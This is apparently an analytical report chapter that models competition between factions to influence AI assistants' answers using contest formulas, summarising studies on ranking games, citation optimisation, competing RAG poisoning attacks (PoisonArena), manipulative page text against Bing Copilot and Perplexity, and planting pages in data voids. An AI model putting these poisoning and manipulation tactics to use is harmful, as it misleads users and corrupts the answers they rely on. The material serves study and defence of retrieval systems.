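Tullock's formula is convenient, but it can guide policy well only if persuasion resembles it in some way. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, derive it from how a judge weighs evidence. A plaintiff and a defendant each spend money on gathering evidence, and the strength of their evidence rises predictably with their spending. The judge starts with some belief about the defendant's guilt and updates it by Bayes' rule, multiplying the initial odds of guilt by a likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of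 the evidence if the defendant is guilty, divided by its probability if he is innocent.

Skaperdas and Vaidya assume that the likelihood ratio equals the relative strength of the two sides' evidence, raised to a power. They borrow this assumption from experiments on perception, in which people's sense of brightness and loudness follows a similar rule. If evidence is also proportional to spending, and the judge starts at even odds with no bias, the judge's final odds are (x1/x2)^r. Converting those odds to a probability gives Tullock's formula.

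The judge must still turn a belief into a verdict. A judge who believes the plaintiff with 67% confidence might rule for the plaintiff in 67% of such cases, and the plaintiff's chance of winning then follows the formula exactly. A judge might instead rule for the plaintiff whenever confidence passes some threshold. If both parties know the judge's starting belief, they know how large a lead they need, and the contest becomes an all-pay auction. If they consider every starting belief equally likely, they cannot tell how large a lead they need, and the chance of winning again rises smoothly with spending.

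Both ways of deriving the formula are plausible for assistants. Their replies vary from one run to the next, much like the verdicts of the judge who rules in proportion to confidence. Factions also don't know exactly which way a model leans before it retrieves anything.

This derivation assumes that the judge takes evidence at face value, regardless of who paid for it. ChatGPT behaved much like this judge when it cited the Kalamazoo Beacon as if it were an ordinary local newspaper. The assumption fits less well for systems that demote untrusted sites, as Google appears to have done with the Beacon's network, because the same money then buys the operator of such a site less evidence than it buys a reputable publisher.

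Tullock's formula can also be derived from models that include luck. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) surveys models in which each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. If the random factors follow a certain distribution, Tullock's formula gives each side's exact chance of winning. Decisiveness, r, is then higher when luck matters less, and when r is close to zero, the outcome depends almost entirely on luck. For example, a faction may publish the better page and still lose a user because of how that user worded the question.

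Economists already apply this reasoning to lobbying. Langtry uses Tullock's formula with r = 1 to model a struggle between a government and interest groups over legislators' votes, and cites Skaperdas and Vaidya's derivation in support. In *Contested Persuasion*, Skaperdas and Vaidya discuss lobbying of legislatures, executive agencies and courts in the same terms. These are arguments that the formula is reasonable, but we would need measurements to tell whether it matches the rate at which assistants pick one side's pages over the other's.

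### When the size of the lead matters

In Tullock's formula, a faction that spends nothing loses everything to any rival that spends even a dollar. That prediction is roughly right for a county race that nobody else has written about. But a language model has learned both sides' arguments on abortion from its training data, and would probably still describe them if one side stopped publishing.

Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two amounts instead of their ratio:

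p1 = 1 / (1 + e^(k·(x2 − x1)))

The number k plays a similar role to r. If the stakes are again 200 and 100 and k is 0.04, faction 1 spends 44.1 and faction 2 spends nothing, yet faction 2 gets 15% of the answers. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, k is also 0.04 but both stakes are 100. Neither side spends anything, and they share the prize equally. Such a truce is impossible under Tullock's formula, because if neither side spent anything, either could take the whole prize by spending a dollar.

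Hirshleifer thought that the difference form suited conflicts in which the loser has somewhere to retreat, information is poor or the winner gets tired. Skaperdas and Vaidya reach another version of it by making evidence uncertain. In that version, money buys only a chance of finding a persuasive item, such as a document or a witness. If h(x) is the chance that spending x turns one up, and the judge treats the two sides alike, then

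p1 = 1/2 + (b/2)·[h(x1) − h(x2)]

where b, a number between 0 and 1, measures how far one such item moves the judge. For example, if faction 1 has an 80% chance of finding a persuasive study, faction 2 has a 40% chance and b is 0.5, then p1 is 0.6. What faction 1 gains from another dollar does not depend on what faction 2 spends, so neither side needs to respond to the other's budget. The arms race in which each side publishes more because the other does would not occur. In the difference-form contests that Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya (2016), in *Difference‐Form Persuasion Contests*, analysed, the contestants use up only part of the prize's value.

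Under the difference form, a lead of ten articles would matter as much when the rival has 10,000 articles as when it has none. But search systems compare pages with one another, so a lead of that size probably matters less on a crowded subject, and the ratio form is the better starting point for most questions. Jia and colleagues mention a variant of the ratio form that adds a constant to each side's effort, which could represent what others have already written. If each side begins with existing material equivalent to 50 of spending, new spending of 44.4 by faction 1 and 22.2 by faction 2 would give faction 1 only 57% of the answers, compared with 67% on a question that nobody had covered before.

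### Adding the strength of the evidence

So far a dollar has been equally effective for both sides, even though one of them may be right. An accurate claim is usually easier to support. Its defenders can cite official records and find independent experts who agree, while their opponents have to search harder or make things up. The *evidence advantage*, a, is how many times more effective a unit of spending is for the side that the evidence supports. If that side is faction 1, the formula becomes

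p1 = a·x1^r / (a·x1^r + x2^r)

Economists have used this form to model lawsuits, where one party has the facts on its side. In *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle* (Hirshleifer and Osborne, 2001), as described in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality* (Osório and Luppi, 2019), the defendant's degree of fault sets the weights. A degree of fault of 0.8 corresponds to a = 4, so if both sides spend the same amount, the plaintiff wins 80% of the time, whatever the value of r.

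The factions spend in proportion to their stakes even when the evidence favours one of them. Suppose the evidence favours faction 1 with a = 4, but the answer is worth 100 to faction 1 and 300 to faction 2. At r = 1 the factions spend 24.5 and 73.5, and faction 1 gets 57% of the answers. At r = 0.5 they spend 10.5 and 31.6, and faction 1 gets 70%. Without the evidence advantage, faction 1 would get 25% at r = 1 and 37% at r = 0.5.

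Lower decisiveness helps the better-supported side here because it weakens the effect of money but not the effect of evidence. To bring the answer back to even, faction 2 would have to outspend faction 1 by four to one at r = 1, and by sixteen to one at r = 0.5.

This result depends on where the evidence enters the formula. In Skaperdas and Vaidya's model, the truth makes strong evidence easier to produce, and the judge's sensitivity applies to all of the evidence, so the exponent covers a as well as x1. With the same stakes and r = 0.5, faction 1 would get only 54% of the answers, down from 57% at r = 1, because a less sensitive judge responds less to good evidence as well as to expensive evidence.

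Which version describes an assistant depends on what its lab discounts. If the lab gives little weight to the fortieth article repeating a claim but full weight to a well-designed study, it reduces the effect of volume without changing the effect of quality. If it trains the assistant to treat both sides' cases the same regardless of what it retrieves, it reduces the effect of both. Hirshleifer and Osborne found that the fairness of verdicts depends on how decisive effort is relative to true fault, so a lab that wants accurate answers should try to reduce the influence of effort without reducing the influence of the facts.

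Even a large evidence advantage has limited value in this formula, because a faction with enough money can always overcome it. Osório and Luppi object to the same feature in models of lawsuits, since in court even unlimited effort may not guarantee a win. They propose a formula in which part of a weak argument helps the opponent, who can point out its flaws:

p1 = (s1·x1 + (1 − s2)·x2) / (x1 + x2)

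Here s1 and s2 are the fractions of each side's arguments that hold up. If s1 is 0.9 and s2 is 0.6, faction 2 can never get more than 60% of the answers, however much it spends, because faction 1 can rebut the rest of what it publishes. Faction 1 can never get more than 90%. This seems realistic for an assistant that checks claims against each other. It is less realistic for one that only condenses what it retrieves, since unsupported claims then mislead readers without hurting the faction that published them. A lab could also impose such limits by guaranteeing each side a minimum weight.

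### Two yardsticks for a lab's policies

Two measurements based on the model can help compare the policies a lab might adopt. *Spending sensitivity* is how far the answer moves when one side's spending doubles relative to the other's. *Evidence sensitivity* is how far the answer moves when the evidence for one side grows stronger. On a factual question, a good policy has low spending sensitivity and high evidence sensitivity. On a question of values, a lab mainly needs to keep spending sensitivity low.

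At r = 1, doubling faction 1's spending raises its share from 50% to 67%, but from 90% to only 95%. Both measurements therefore need a common starting point, and the following figures all start from an even split.

| Decisiveness | p1 after faction 1's spending doubles | p1 after its evidence doubles in strength, if r applies only to spending | p1 after its evidence doubles in strength, if r applies to evidence too |
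|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| r = 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| r = 2 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

At r = 2, a faction that doubles its budget gains 30 percentage points, while one whose evidence becomes twice as strong may gain only 17. At r = 0.5, doubling the budget gains 9 points and doubling the strength of the evidence still gains 17, provided that the lab has discounted volume and not quality. If the lab has discounted both, the assistant becomes less responsive to budgets and evidence alike without becoming more accurate. Refusal is the extreme case, since an assistant that never answers responds to neither.

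A lab could estimate both figures by experiment. It could take a question with equal numbers of pages on each side, double the number for one side, and count how often the replies change. It could then restore the balance, replace a weak study with a strong one that reaches the same conclusion, and count again. The number of pages is only a stand-in for money, because some pages cost far more than others, but it is the part of a faction's effort that the lab can see.

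These tests hold the other side's spending fixed, whereas a real rival would respond. In Tullock's model, this response makes little difference. If the factions start with equal stakes, faction 1's stake doubles, and both sides adjust, faction 1 ends up spending twice as much as faction 2 at r = 0.5 or r = 1, so the answer moves as far as in the table. At r = 2, stakes of two to one are too unequal for both sides to settle on fixed amounts. Faction 2 then spends nothing half the time, and faction 1 gets 75% of the answers instead of 80%.

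### Unknown stakes, unknown rules and answers with several parts

A weakness of the model is that nobody observes the factions' stakes, which is why the earlier estimate for a House race covered such a wide range. The factions themselves lack some of this information, and theorists have modeled contests where this is so. Gallice (2018), in *Rent-seeking contests with private valuations*, solves a contest in which each player knows its own stake but only the average of the distribution from which everyone's stakes come. *Unique equilibrium in contests with incomplete information* gives conditions under which a single equilibrium exists even when players have private information about stakes, costs, budgets and the contest's formula.

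The lab's ignorance of the stakes is a separate problem, and the better reply to it is that neither yardstick includes them. A lab can measure how far its assistant's answers move when one side doubles its output without knowing why that side cares. It needs the stakes only to predict how much the factions will spend, and mistakes in that prediction matter less when decisiveness is lower. If a lab believes the stakes are two to one when they are four to one, its forecast of p1 is off by 13 points at r = 1 (0.67 instead of 0.80) but by only 8 points at r = 0.5 (0.59 instead of 0.67).

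Factions also don't know r, which the lab can change without telling anyone. But if they make the same mistake about r, it changes how much they waste more than it changes what the assistant says. If both factions in the original example act as though r were 1 when it is really 0.5, they spend 44.4 and 22.2 instead of 24.3 and 12.1. Faction 1 still spends twice as much as faction 2, so it still gets 59% of the answers.

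The factions may also reach the equilibrium by trial and error. In *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) extended Tullock's contest to people who compete for an online audience with one another and with AI-generated material. They proved that, under mild conditions, the contest has one equilibrium and belongs to a class of games in which several simple learning methods reach it. Some of these methods require players to know only the results of their own choices. A campaign could in principle learn this way by publishing more, checking its share of the replies with a tracking tool, and continuing only if the gain covered the cost.

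Learning of this kind takes many rounds under stable rules, and factions may have neither. ChatGPT's use of the Ballot Brief, for example, dropped sharply between The Washington Post's two rounds of tests. Elections also limit the number of rounds because they end on a fixed date, so convergence is more plausible in long disputes such as the one over Israel. Yao and colleagues' result also applies only to contests that are not very decisive, because they assume that each additional piece of content costs at least as much as the last. In the plain Tullock contest, this assumption corresponds to an r of at most 1, and to an r of 0.5 if costs rise with the square of output. The result therefore offers little reassurance about contests in which a slight lead wins nearly everything.

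The last objection is that an answer is not a single quantity. A reply has an opening, an order, a choice of sources and perhaps a sentence of criticism, and a faction may do well on some of these and badly on others. In the simplest case, each faction values each part separately, and work on one part doesn't affect the cost of work on another. The factions then play a separate Tullock contest over each part. Suppose first place in the reply is worth 200 to faction 1 and 100 to faction 2, while the sentence about a candidate's record is worth 50 to faction 1 and 150 to faction 2. At r = 1, faction 1 wins first place 67% of the time but gets its preferred sentence only 25% of the time. Yao and colleagues use the same simplification to analyze competition over many topics one at a time.

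With a fixed budget, spending more on one contest leaves less for the others, but the rule for dividing the budget can still be simple. In Langtry's model, a government has limited political capital, faces many lobbying contests and cannot make deals. It divides its capital among the contests in proportion to their importance. A campaign with a fixed website budget might reasonably divide it the same way among the issues its voters ask about.

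Treating the parts of an answer as separate contests works poorly when their effects on readers depend on one another. In Claude's reply about affordability, for example, the criticism of Gavin Newsom may have undone the benefit of getting the most space. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric* (2026) analyses two unequal contestants who fight many battles at once, and gives a condition under which they have a single equilibrium in which neither randomises. Its examples include the American electoral college and the patent dispute between Apple and Samsung, in which a court would grant an injunction only if it found enough separate infringements. Readers may similarly forgive one criticism in an assistant's answer but not three. For such questions, a lab would do better to define p1 as the share of readers who favour faction 1 after reading the answer, which it can learn only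 by asking them.

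## Competition for the pages an assistant reads

In the basic model, a faction's money directly buys a share of the answers. When an assistant searches the web, however, a faction has to pay for pages first, and those pages compete to be among the few the assistant retrieves. Computer scientists studied this kind of competition before assistants existed. *Competitive Search* (Kurland and Tennenholtz, 2022) describes the web as a setting in which authors want their documents to rank highly and rewrite them in response to the rankings. A search engine therefore influences what people publish as well as what they read.

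### The publisher game

Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, model this competition as a game in which each publisher chooses what document to produce. In the simplest version, the publisher just chooses one topic. Users ask about the topics in known proportions, and for each question a ranking rule selects the page that comes first, possibly at random. A publisher earns 1 for each question on which its page comes first. Lower places earn nothing, because users give most of their attention to the top result.

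Suppose two thirds of the questions about a housing dispute concern rent caps and one third concern zoning, and two publishers write equally well about both. If they split the topics, every user finds a relevant page. If both write about rent caps, each ranks first for half of those questions, or a third of all questions. Neither would gain by switching to zoning, so this is an equilibrium, even though a third of users find nothing relevant. The best possible outcome serves 1.5 times as many users as this equilibrium, a ratio that game theorists call the price of anarchy. Ben Basat and colleagues proved that no ranking rule can guarantee a better ratio in this version of the game.

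### Why ranking by relevance can backfire

Search engines traditionally rank pages by their estimated probability of being relevant. This rule is best under fairly mild assumptions if the pages never change. Ben Basat and colleagues proved that it can stop being best once authors adapt their pages to it, if some authors write better than others or if one page can cover two topics. Under their version of the rule, a page devoted to one topic always outranks a page that covers two, so publishers have a reason to narrow their pages even when broader ones would serve readers well.

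Differences in quality cause the problem, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 60% of questions concern rent caps and 40% concern zoning. A newspaper can write a page of quality 1 on either topic. A tenants' association can write one of quality 0.9 on rent caps but only 0.2 on zoning. Each publisher's payoff is the share of questions it wins, multiplied by the quality of its page. Under relevance ranking, the newspaper writes about rent caps, the larger topic, because its page beats the association's there. The association cannot win on rent caps, so it publishes its poor page on zoning. Users get an average quality of 0.68.

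Now suppose the search engine tosses a coin whenever both publishers cover the same topic. The association does better on rent caps, whatever the newspaper does. The newspaper would win only half of the rent-cap questions, worth 0.3, so it moves to zoning, where it earns 0.4. Average quality rises to 0.94. The two publishers now cover different topics, so the search engine never has to toss the coin. Ben Basat and colleagues found that randomised ranking improves on relevance ranking in several versions of their game, but not all.

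Competition for rank can also slowly reduce the information available to users. A publisher whose page ranks low on popular questions may cut the sections that no other site has to make the more common ones stand out, and later users lose that information. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) describes the result as a loss of topical diversity, which a lab could try to counter by ranking for diversity directly. The paper also found that some changes to real web pages resembled those that people make in controlled ranking contests, but it had no direct evidence that the pages' authors were trying to rank higher.

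Ben Basat and colleagues assume that a publisher gains exactly as much from a page as the reader does. That is often untrue of factions, which benefit from a misleading page if it persuades people. Ranking an accurate page and a deceptive one at random gives the deceptive one half the readers, and its publisher has no reason to move to another topic. On divisive questions, randomised ranking is therefore safer among pages that have already passed some test of quality.

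### When the target moves

In ordinary search, publishers compete to match a fixed query. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, model what changes when a system writes an answer and cites sources for it. They treat documents and answers as points in a space in which similar texts lie close together. The answer is

y = α·m + (1 − α)·z

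where m is the average of the retrieved documents, z represents what the platform would say without them, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on retrieval. A publisher's chance of getting the top citation rises as its document gets closer to the answer. It also pays a cost for moving away from what it originally wanted to write. Because each retrieved document pulls the answer towards itself, the target can move whenever a publisher edits a page.

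Publishers in this model learn by trial, with one publisher at a time making a change that improves its payoff. Whether they reach a point where nobody can gain any more depends on how the system awards citations.

If the document closest to the answer gets the whole citation, as in an all-pay auction, some versions of the game have no stable outcome, and simulations with five publishers hardly ever reached one. Under a smoother rule, the chance of a citation falls gradually with distance from the answer. With two publishers, this rule has the same form as Hirshleifer's difference formula, with closeness to the answer in place of spending. Publishers reached a stable outcome under it in every simulation in which the system used all the documents, but they can keep changing their documents forever if the rule is sensitive enough to small differences. Only a linear rule, which scores a document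 by how much closer it is to the answer than its rivals are on average, guaranteed stability, and only if the system used every document. Assistants that search the web read a small selection, so that guarantee does not cover them.

In most of the simulations, giving the whole citation to the closest document produced more relevant answers and citations than the two stabler rules, even though publishers never stopped editing. Answers also became less relevant as α rose and publishers gained more influence over them. This supports giving the model's own knowledge some weight, provided that factions have not shaped that knowledge too.

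Unlike these publishers, who will adjust their message to get citations, a faction wants citations as a means of changing the answer. In the model's terms, a faction faces a very high penalty for moving, so it would hold its position and try to pull the answer towards it.

### What gets a page cited

Much of the advice that consultants sell is about how to word a page. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested such advice on more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents. The queries cover three areas of product recommendation (retail goods, video games and books) and three of question answering (general web queries, news and debates). The debate set contains 142 controversial questions, with text from websites on both sides. For each query, the researchers gave a model a fixed set of documents, rewrote one of them and checked whether the model cited it earlier than before.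 Some rewrites added statistics, quotations or references. Others simplified the language, made the tone more authoritative or put a summary at the top.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, only three of 54 combinations of rewriting method and subject area brought a statistically significant gain, all in retail or video games. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, none did. On debates, adding statistics made GPT-4o mini cite a page 0.8 places later on average. Polishing the prose was the best rewrite for debates, but its gain of 0.32 places was too small to rule out chance. Moving an unchanged page to the top of the documents that the model reads gained 1.54 places on debates and 2.77 in retail.

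An earlier paper by Aggarwal and colleagues, which introduced GEO, was more optimistic. Puerto and colleagues attribute the difference to what each paper measured. They say Aggarwal's team mainly counted the words an answer devotes to a page, which need not reflect the model's preference for it. Factions may still care about the word count, since a longer account of their case could persuade more readers than a citation nearer the top of the answer.

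Because position matters, a faction should usually spend on its search ranking before its wording. The importance of ranking favours established publishers, which already rank well on popular subjects. They have less of an advantage on obscure subjects, where the Kalamazoo Beacon became a regular source for ChatGPT in little more than five weeks.

Puerto and colleagues also tested what happens when rivals adopt the same method. In retail and video games, they raised the number of pages using it from one of the ten to all ten. The average gain fell steadily to near zero. Part of this decline was unavoidable, because ten pages cannot all move up the same list. No method had worked reliably on debates, so the experiment cannot show how quickly competition would reduce a gain there.

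Wording matters more when two pages are otherwise alike. Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), in *What Gets Cited*, gave six models two documents at a time and recorded which one the answer cited first. The documents were product reviews with invented brand names, and each pair differed in only one of 18 respects. The researchers tested both orders to separate the effects of content and position. Over 252,000 trials, four factors mattered in all six models: staying on topic, stating a price, having a recent date instead of an old one, and coming first in the list. About 86% of answers linked to only one of the two documents.

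The researchers report these effects as odds ratios, which play the same role as the evidence advantage, a, when two sides spend equally. For GPT-5.2, supporting claims with evidence had an odds ratio of about 2.1, so in a typical pair the page with evidence would come first about 68% of the time. Replacing an old date with a recent one had an odds ratio above 10,000. A publisher can change a date without spending anything, and the change doesn't affect whether a claim is true.

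A recent date may matter less in an argument about abortion than in a product review, where readers have good reason to want current prices. But the comparison shows how an assistant can respond strongly to a signal that is easy to produce and only modestly to evidence. A lab could partly fix this by checking when a page's content last changed substantively.

### Several attackers and one question

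Researchers have also studied deliberate attacks, in which someone plants documents to make an assistant give a wrong answer. In *Content Promotion as a Strategic Game*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues argue that content promotion is a game between publishers, and they criticise several papers on attacks and optimisation for leaving rivals out.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, study attackers who compete with one another. They reason that the questions most worth attacking, such as those about an election, are also the ones several groups have a stake in. In their test, PoisonArena, several attackers add documents to the collection that an assistant searches, and each tries to make the assistant give a different wrong answer to the same question. They tested seven existing attack methods, first alone and then in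 repeated random matches between two or more.

| Method | Success rate alone | Success rate against rivals | Strength score (θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 0.87 | 0.58 | 1.69 |
| PoisonedRAG (white-box) | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 0.74 | 0.08 | −0.23 |
| AdvDecoding | 0.49 | 0.11 | −0.14 |
| CorpusPoison | 0.41 | 0.06 | −0.35 |
| ContentPoison | 0.36 | 0.01 | −0.53 |
| GARAG | 0.07 | 0.01 | −0.56 |

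The white-box version of PoisonedRAG, which assumes inside knowledge of the search system, was almost as successful as GASLITE when each acted alone. Against rivals, its success rate fell from 0.84 to 0.12, while GASLITE remained the strongest method by a wide margin. The difference arose largely at retrieval, where GASLITE's documents still reached the model nearly every time but rivals' documents crowded out most of PoisonedRAG's. GASLITE also ranked first under each of the three defences the researchers tried.

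Some methods that were weaker alone beat stronger ones in direct competition. AdvDecoding's success rate alone was 25 percentage points lower than that of the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, but AdvDecoding consistently won when the two competed. CorpusPoison succeeded only 41% of the time alone, but it beat both versions of PoisonedRAG. So when a consultant demonstrates a technique on a question that nobody else is contesting, a campaign learns little about how the technique will perform against an opponent.

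Timing also mattered. ContentPoison never succeeded when it went before CorpusPoison, but it succeeded 10% of the time when both acted at the same time and 40% of the time when it went second and could use what CorpusPoison had already planted. An election campaign might likewise gain by waiting to see its opponent's pages, but it would have less time to reach voters.

### From win rates to the contest formula

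Chen and colleagues calculate each method's strength score with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians use to rank competitors from the results of their matches. If two methods have scores θ1 and θ2, the chance that the first beats the second is

P = e^θ1 / (e^θ1 + e^θ2)

This is Tullock's formula with e^θ in place of x^r. The two give the same probabilities when θ = r·ln(x), where ln is the natural logarithm. Raising a faction's score by a given amount therefore has the same effect as multiplying its spending by a fixed factor.

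GASLITE scores 1.6907 and white-box PoisonedRAG scores 0.1126, a difference of 1.5781, so GASLITE's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^−1.5781), or about 0.83. If two factions used these methods, the one using PoisonedRAG would need to spend almost five times as much as its rival to have an even chance of winning at r = 1, and more than 23 times as much at r = 0.5. A better technique therefore helps a faction in the same way as better evidence, even if the faction is wrong.

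The figure of 0.83 is approximate because Chen and colleagues stopped the matches once the ranking of the methods was stable, and the scores may not have settled by then. When they repeated the test with paraphrased questions, the black-box version of PoisonedRAG came second, and GASLITE's chance of beating it, estimated from the scores, was about 0.90.

A single score per method can also mispredict head-to-head results. Based on the scores, white-box PoisonedRAG should beat CorpusPoison 61% of the time, but CorpusPoison did better when only those two competed. PoisonedRAG presumably did relatively better in matches with more attackers. The balance between two factions may similarly depend on who else is publishing, which a two-player formula cannot account for.

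An experimenter could measure decisiveness with the Bradley-Terry model by using the same method throughout, varying the number of pages each side publishes, and estimating θ for each number. If each doubling of the number of pages adds the same amount to θ, Tullock's formula fits, and r is that amount divided by the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69). If each additional page adds the same amount instead, Hirshleifer's difference formula fits better.

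If one side doubles its pages from an even split, such a test would need only about 280 replies on a single question to distinguish an r of 1 from an r of 0.5 roughly four times in five, though a lab would want to repeat it on many questions. PoisonArena's scores compare methods, not budgets, so they cannot be used to estimate r.

### When every side manipulates

In Tullock's contest, rivals waste money but still divide the whole prize between them. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, found that manipulation can also shrink the prize. They built web pages for fictitious products and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot and Perplexity to recommend a product. Adding manipulative text to the pages for fictitious cameras raised Copilot's recommendation rate for those cameras from 34% to 59%, slightly above its rate for real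 cameras from established brands.

The researchers then had four products compete and varied how many used such text. A product's owner could gain by using it no matter how many competitors already did. But when all four manipulated the assistants, the assistants recommended them less often than when none did. Claude 3 Opus, accessed through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything once it encountered several attacks.

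This competition is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly but all would do better if everyone held back. Suppose that two factions each get 50% of replies if neither manipulates. A faction that manipulates alone gets 80% and leaves its rival 10%. If both manipulate, the assistant refuses half the time and each gets 25%. Each faction gains by manipulating whatever its rival does, since 80 is more than 50 and 25 is more than 10, yet both end up with half of what they would get if neither did. Rivals who meet repeatedly might learn to hold back, especially if a lab removes offenders.

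Readers may lose less than the factions do. In a related test, Nestaas and colleagues offered models several news plugins (add-ons that fetch stories). Most drew on a single outlet, but one claimed to combine several. Claude 3 Opus normally chose the combined plugin, though a manipulative description of a rival could override that choice. When several plugins used such descriptions, Claude went back to the combined plugin or chose none. GPT-4 Turbo mostly ignored the combined plugin, so its users would not have had the same protection.

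If an assistant declines to answer whenever it detects manipulation from several sides, a faction that expects an unfavorable answer could plant obvious manipulation to make it refuse. Nestaas and colleagues showed that text on one page can affect how an assistant treats other pages, although this succeeded at most 25% of the time with Copilot. They reported their findings in March 2024, and Microsoft then added protections, so the exact rates are out of date. Factions still have a reason to join in wherever some manipulation works.

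Competition may do harm even when nobody attacks. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 rounds of optimisation in the six subject areas of C-SEO Bench. In each round, one model ranked the pages for each question, and a statistical method identified the five features most closely associated with success. A second model then rewrote about 29% of the pages that had not won, bringing them closer to the winners on those features. It was told to preserve the facts, and an audit found invented material in only 3.4% of the rewrites. A third model judged the pages' quality.

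In all six areas, resemblance to the winners became less correlated with quality. The correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on debates and from 0.11 to 0.06 in retail. Gao and colleagues also ran a version in which pages moved towards randomly chosen features. In that version the retail correlation stayed at about 0.10, which suggests that the decline came from rewriting pages to rank higher rather than from rewriting alone. The comparison is less informative for debates, because the correlation in the random version started at only 0.01.

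These correlations were weak from the beginning, so resemblance to the winners was never a good guide to the quality of debate pages. The pages hardly got worse, and debate pages did not become noticeably more alike. The simulation therefore gives little support to the fear that optimisation will soon ruin what assistants read. But it suggests that a lab cannot treat success under its ranking system as evidence of a page's quality.

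The simulated creators reacted to the latest ranking without taking their rivals into account, but more capable competitors are already possible. In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on the results of simulated ranking contests. The trained models consistently outperformed models that relied on written instructions alone, adapted to strategic opponents and did well under ranking systems not used in training. A faction or consultancy could pay for such training once and then use the model on thousands of questions, which would favour large organisations over a candidate with one website. But the advantage might not last. *Content Promotion as a Strategic Game* notes that a publisher that wins a round may reveal its strategy to competitors, who can copy it.

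### From citations to conclusions

Most of these experiments used products or factual questions, and political disputes differ from both. In PoisonArena, every attacker had to make the model give a wrong answer despite what it had learned in training and any accurate documents it retrieved. A faction in a dispute over immigration can often rely on true statements and leave out the inconvenient ones, which may be easier. But a model's training data contains far more about both sides' arguments on immigration than about a fictitious camera, so a few new pages may change its answer less.

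The debate questions in C-SEO Bench and *CHASE* most closely resemble a contest between factions, but the main results concern citation order and rankings. An assistant can cite a page first and still reject its argument, or cite it only to illustrate what one side believes. ChatGPT's verdict on McCann's plan, for example, varied even though its source stayed the same.

None of these experiments varied the share of retrieved pages on each side of a controversy and recorded how the assistant's conclusion changed. The averaging formula of Dekel and colleagues predicts that each page that changed sides would move the answer by the same amount. Suppose answers about rent caps are scored from 0 (wholly against) to 1 (wholly in favour). The model starts at 0.5 without retrieval, and retrieved pages have a weight of 0.8. If the assistant reads five pages and the number in favour rises from two to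 three, the answer moves by 0.16, from 0.42 to 0.58.

If an assistant instead followed the majority of its sources, its answer would switch from no to yes when the third page did, and a fourth would make no difference. The contest would then be closer to an all-pay auction, because a faction would get nothing for its pages until it had a majority. Google's AI Overviews, which sometimes open with a plain yes or no, may tend to follow the majority on some subjects. A reply that gives some space to both cases would be closer to an average of the sources.

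Assistants may also give some pages much more weight than others on the same side. Nestaas and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wan and colleagues, which found that models given contradictory sources often prefer text that closely overlaps with the user's request. That could help the question-and-answer articles in the 37-site network. Researchers testing how the share of pages on each side affects an assistant's answer would therefore have to keep the pages' wording comparable and shuffle their order. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of one well-placed page for the effect of having more pages.

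## Questions with one-sided coverage, and the contest over training data

On some questions only one side has published anything, and under Tullock's formula that side determines the whole answer, however little it spent. A *data void* is a question that few reliable pages cover, so whoever writes about it supplies the answer.

A faction needs more pages to influence an answer when others have already written about the question. Suppose it wants 90% of the answers to favor its side, every page is equally persuasive, and the other side doesn't respond. If there are no opposing pages, the faction needs only one. Otherwise, at r = 1, it needs nine times as many pages as the other side, such as 9 against 1 or 9,000 against 1,000. At r = 0.5, it needs 81 times as many.

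Assistants tend to resist false claims about heavily covered events. Lawfare reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, asked leading chatbots about the massacre at Bucha in Ukraine. All but DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity; DeepSeek repeated China's official position. When the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested chatbots on some of the most common falsehoods about American elections, they consistently pushed back (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

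Answers to obscure questions are easy to influence, but few people ask those questions, so a faction may also have to work to persuade people to ask them. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, call this priming. In their example, someone on a parents' forum praises a supplement with an invented name and urges others to look it up. Nobody else has used the name, so the search leads to the seller's own page.

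Guerra and colleagues describe several ways a faction can find or create a void, drawing on earlier work on search engines by Golebiewski and boyd. It can coin a term, as in the supplement example, or revive one that has fallen out of use. It can give a familiar idea an unfamiliar name, so that searches miss the established sources. It can also publish before reporters do when news breaks, or encourage people to ask a loaded question that reputable sites have never addressed.

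A void should not last long if opponents notice it, since they would win back half of the answers with a single page of equal quality. Voids persist because opponents have not noticed the question, or because it is worth less to them than the cost of a page. For example, a newspaper will not pay a reporter for a day's work to refute a claim that twenty people will look up.

### What one planted page can do

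Guerra and colleagues invented 56 harmless claims (for example, that the small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all red) and published one page about each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the claims in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. Material from the planted page, or a link to it, appeared in 31% of answers. The assistants attached a warning to only 26.8% of the planted content they used or cited. Neither a sceptical tone nor the choice of assistant made a large difference.

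How easily search engines could find the page mattered much more. The researchers put some pages on an established site, some on new sites that they submitted to Google, and the rest on new sites that they left for search engines to discover. Pages in the first two groups appeared in 42.3% of answers. If the researchers tested every page equally often, those two groups account for all the successes, so pages in the third group never appeared. Money spent on a page therefore has no effect on answers until a search engine indexes it, but submitting a page to Google is free, so this is a low barrier.

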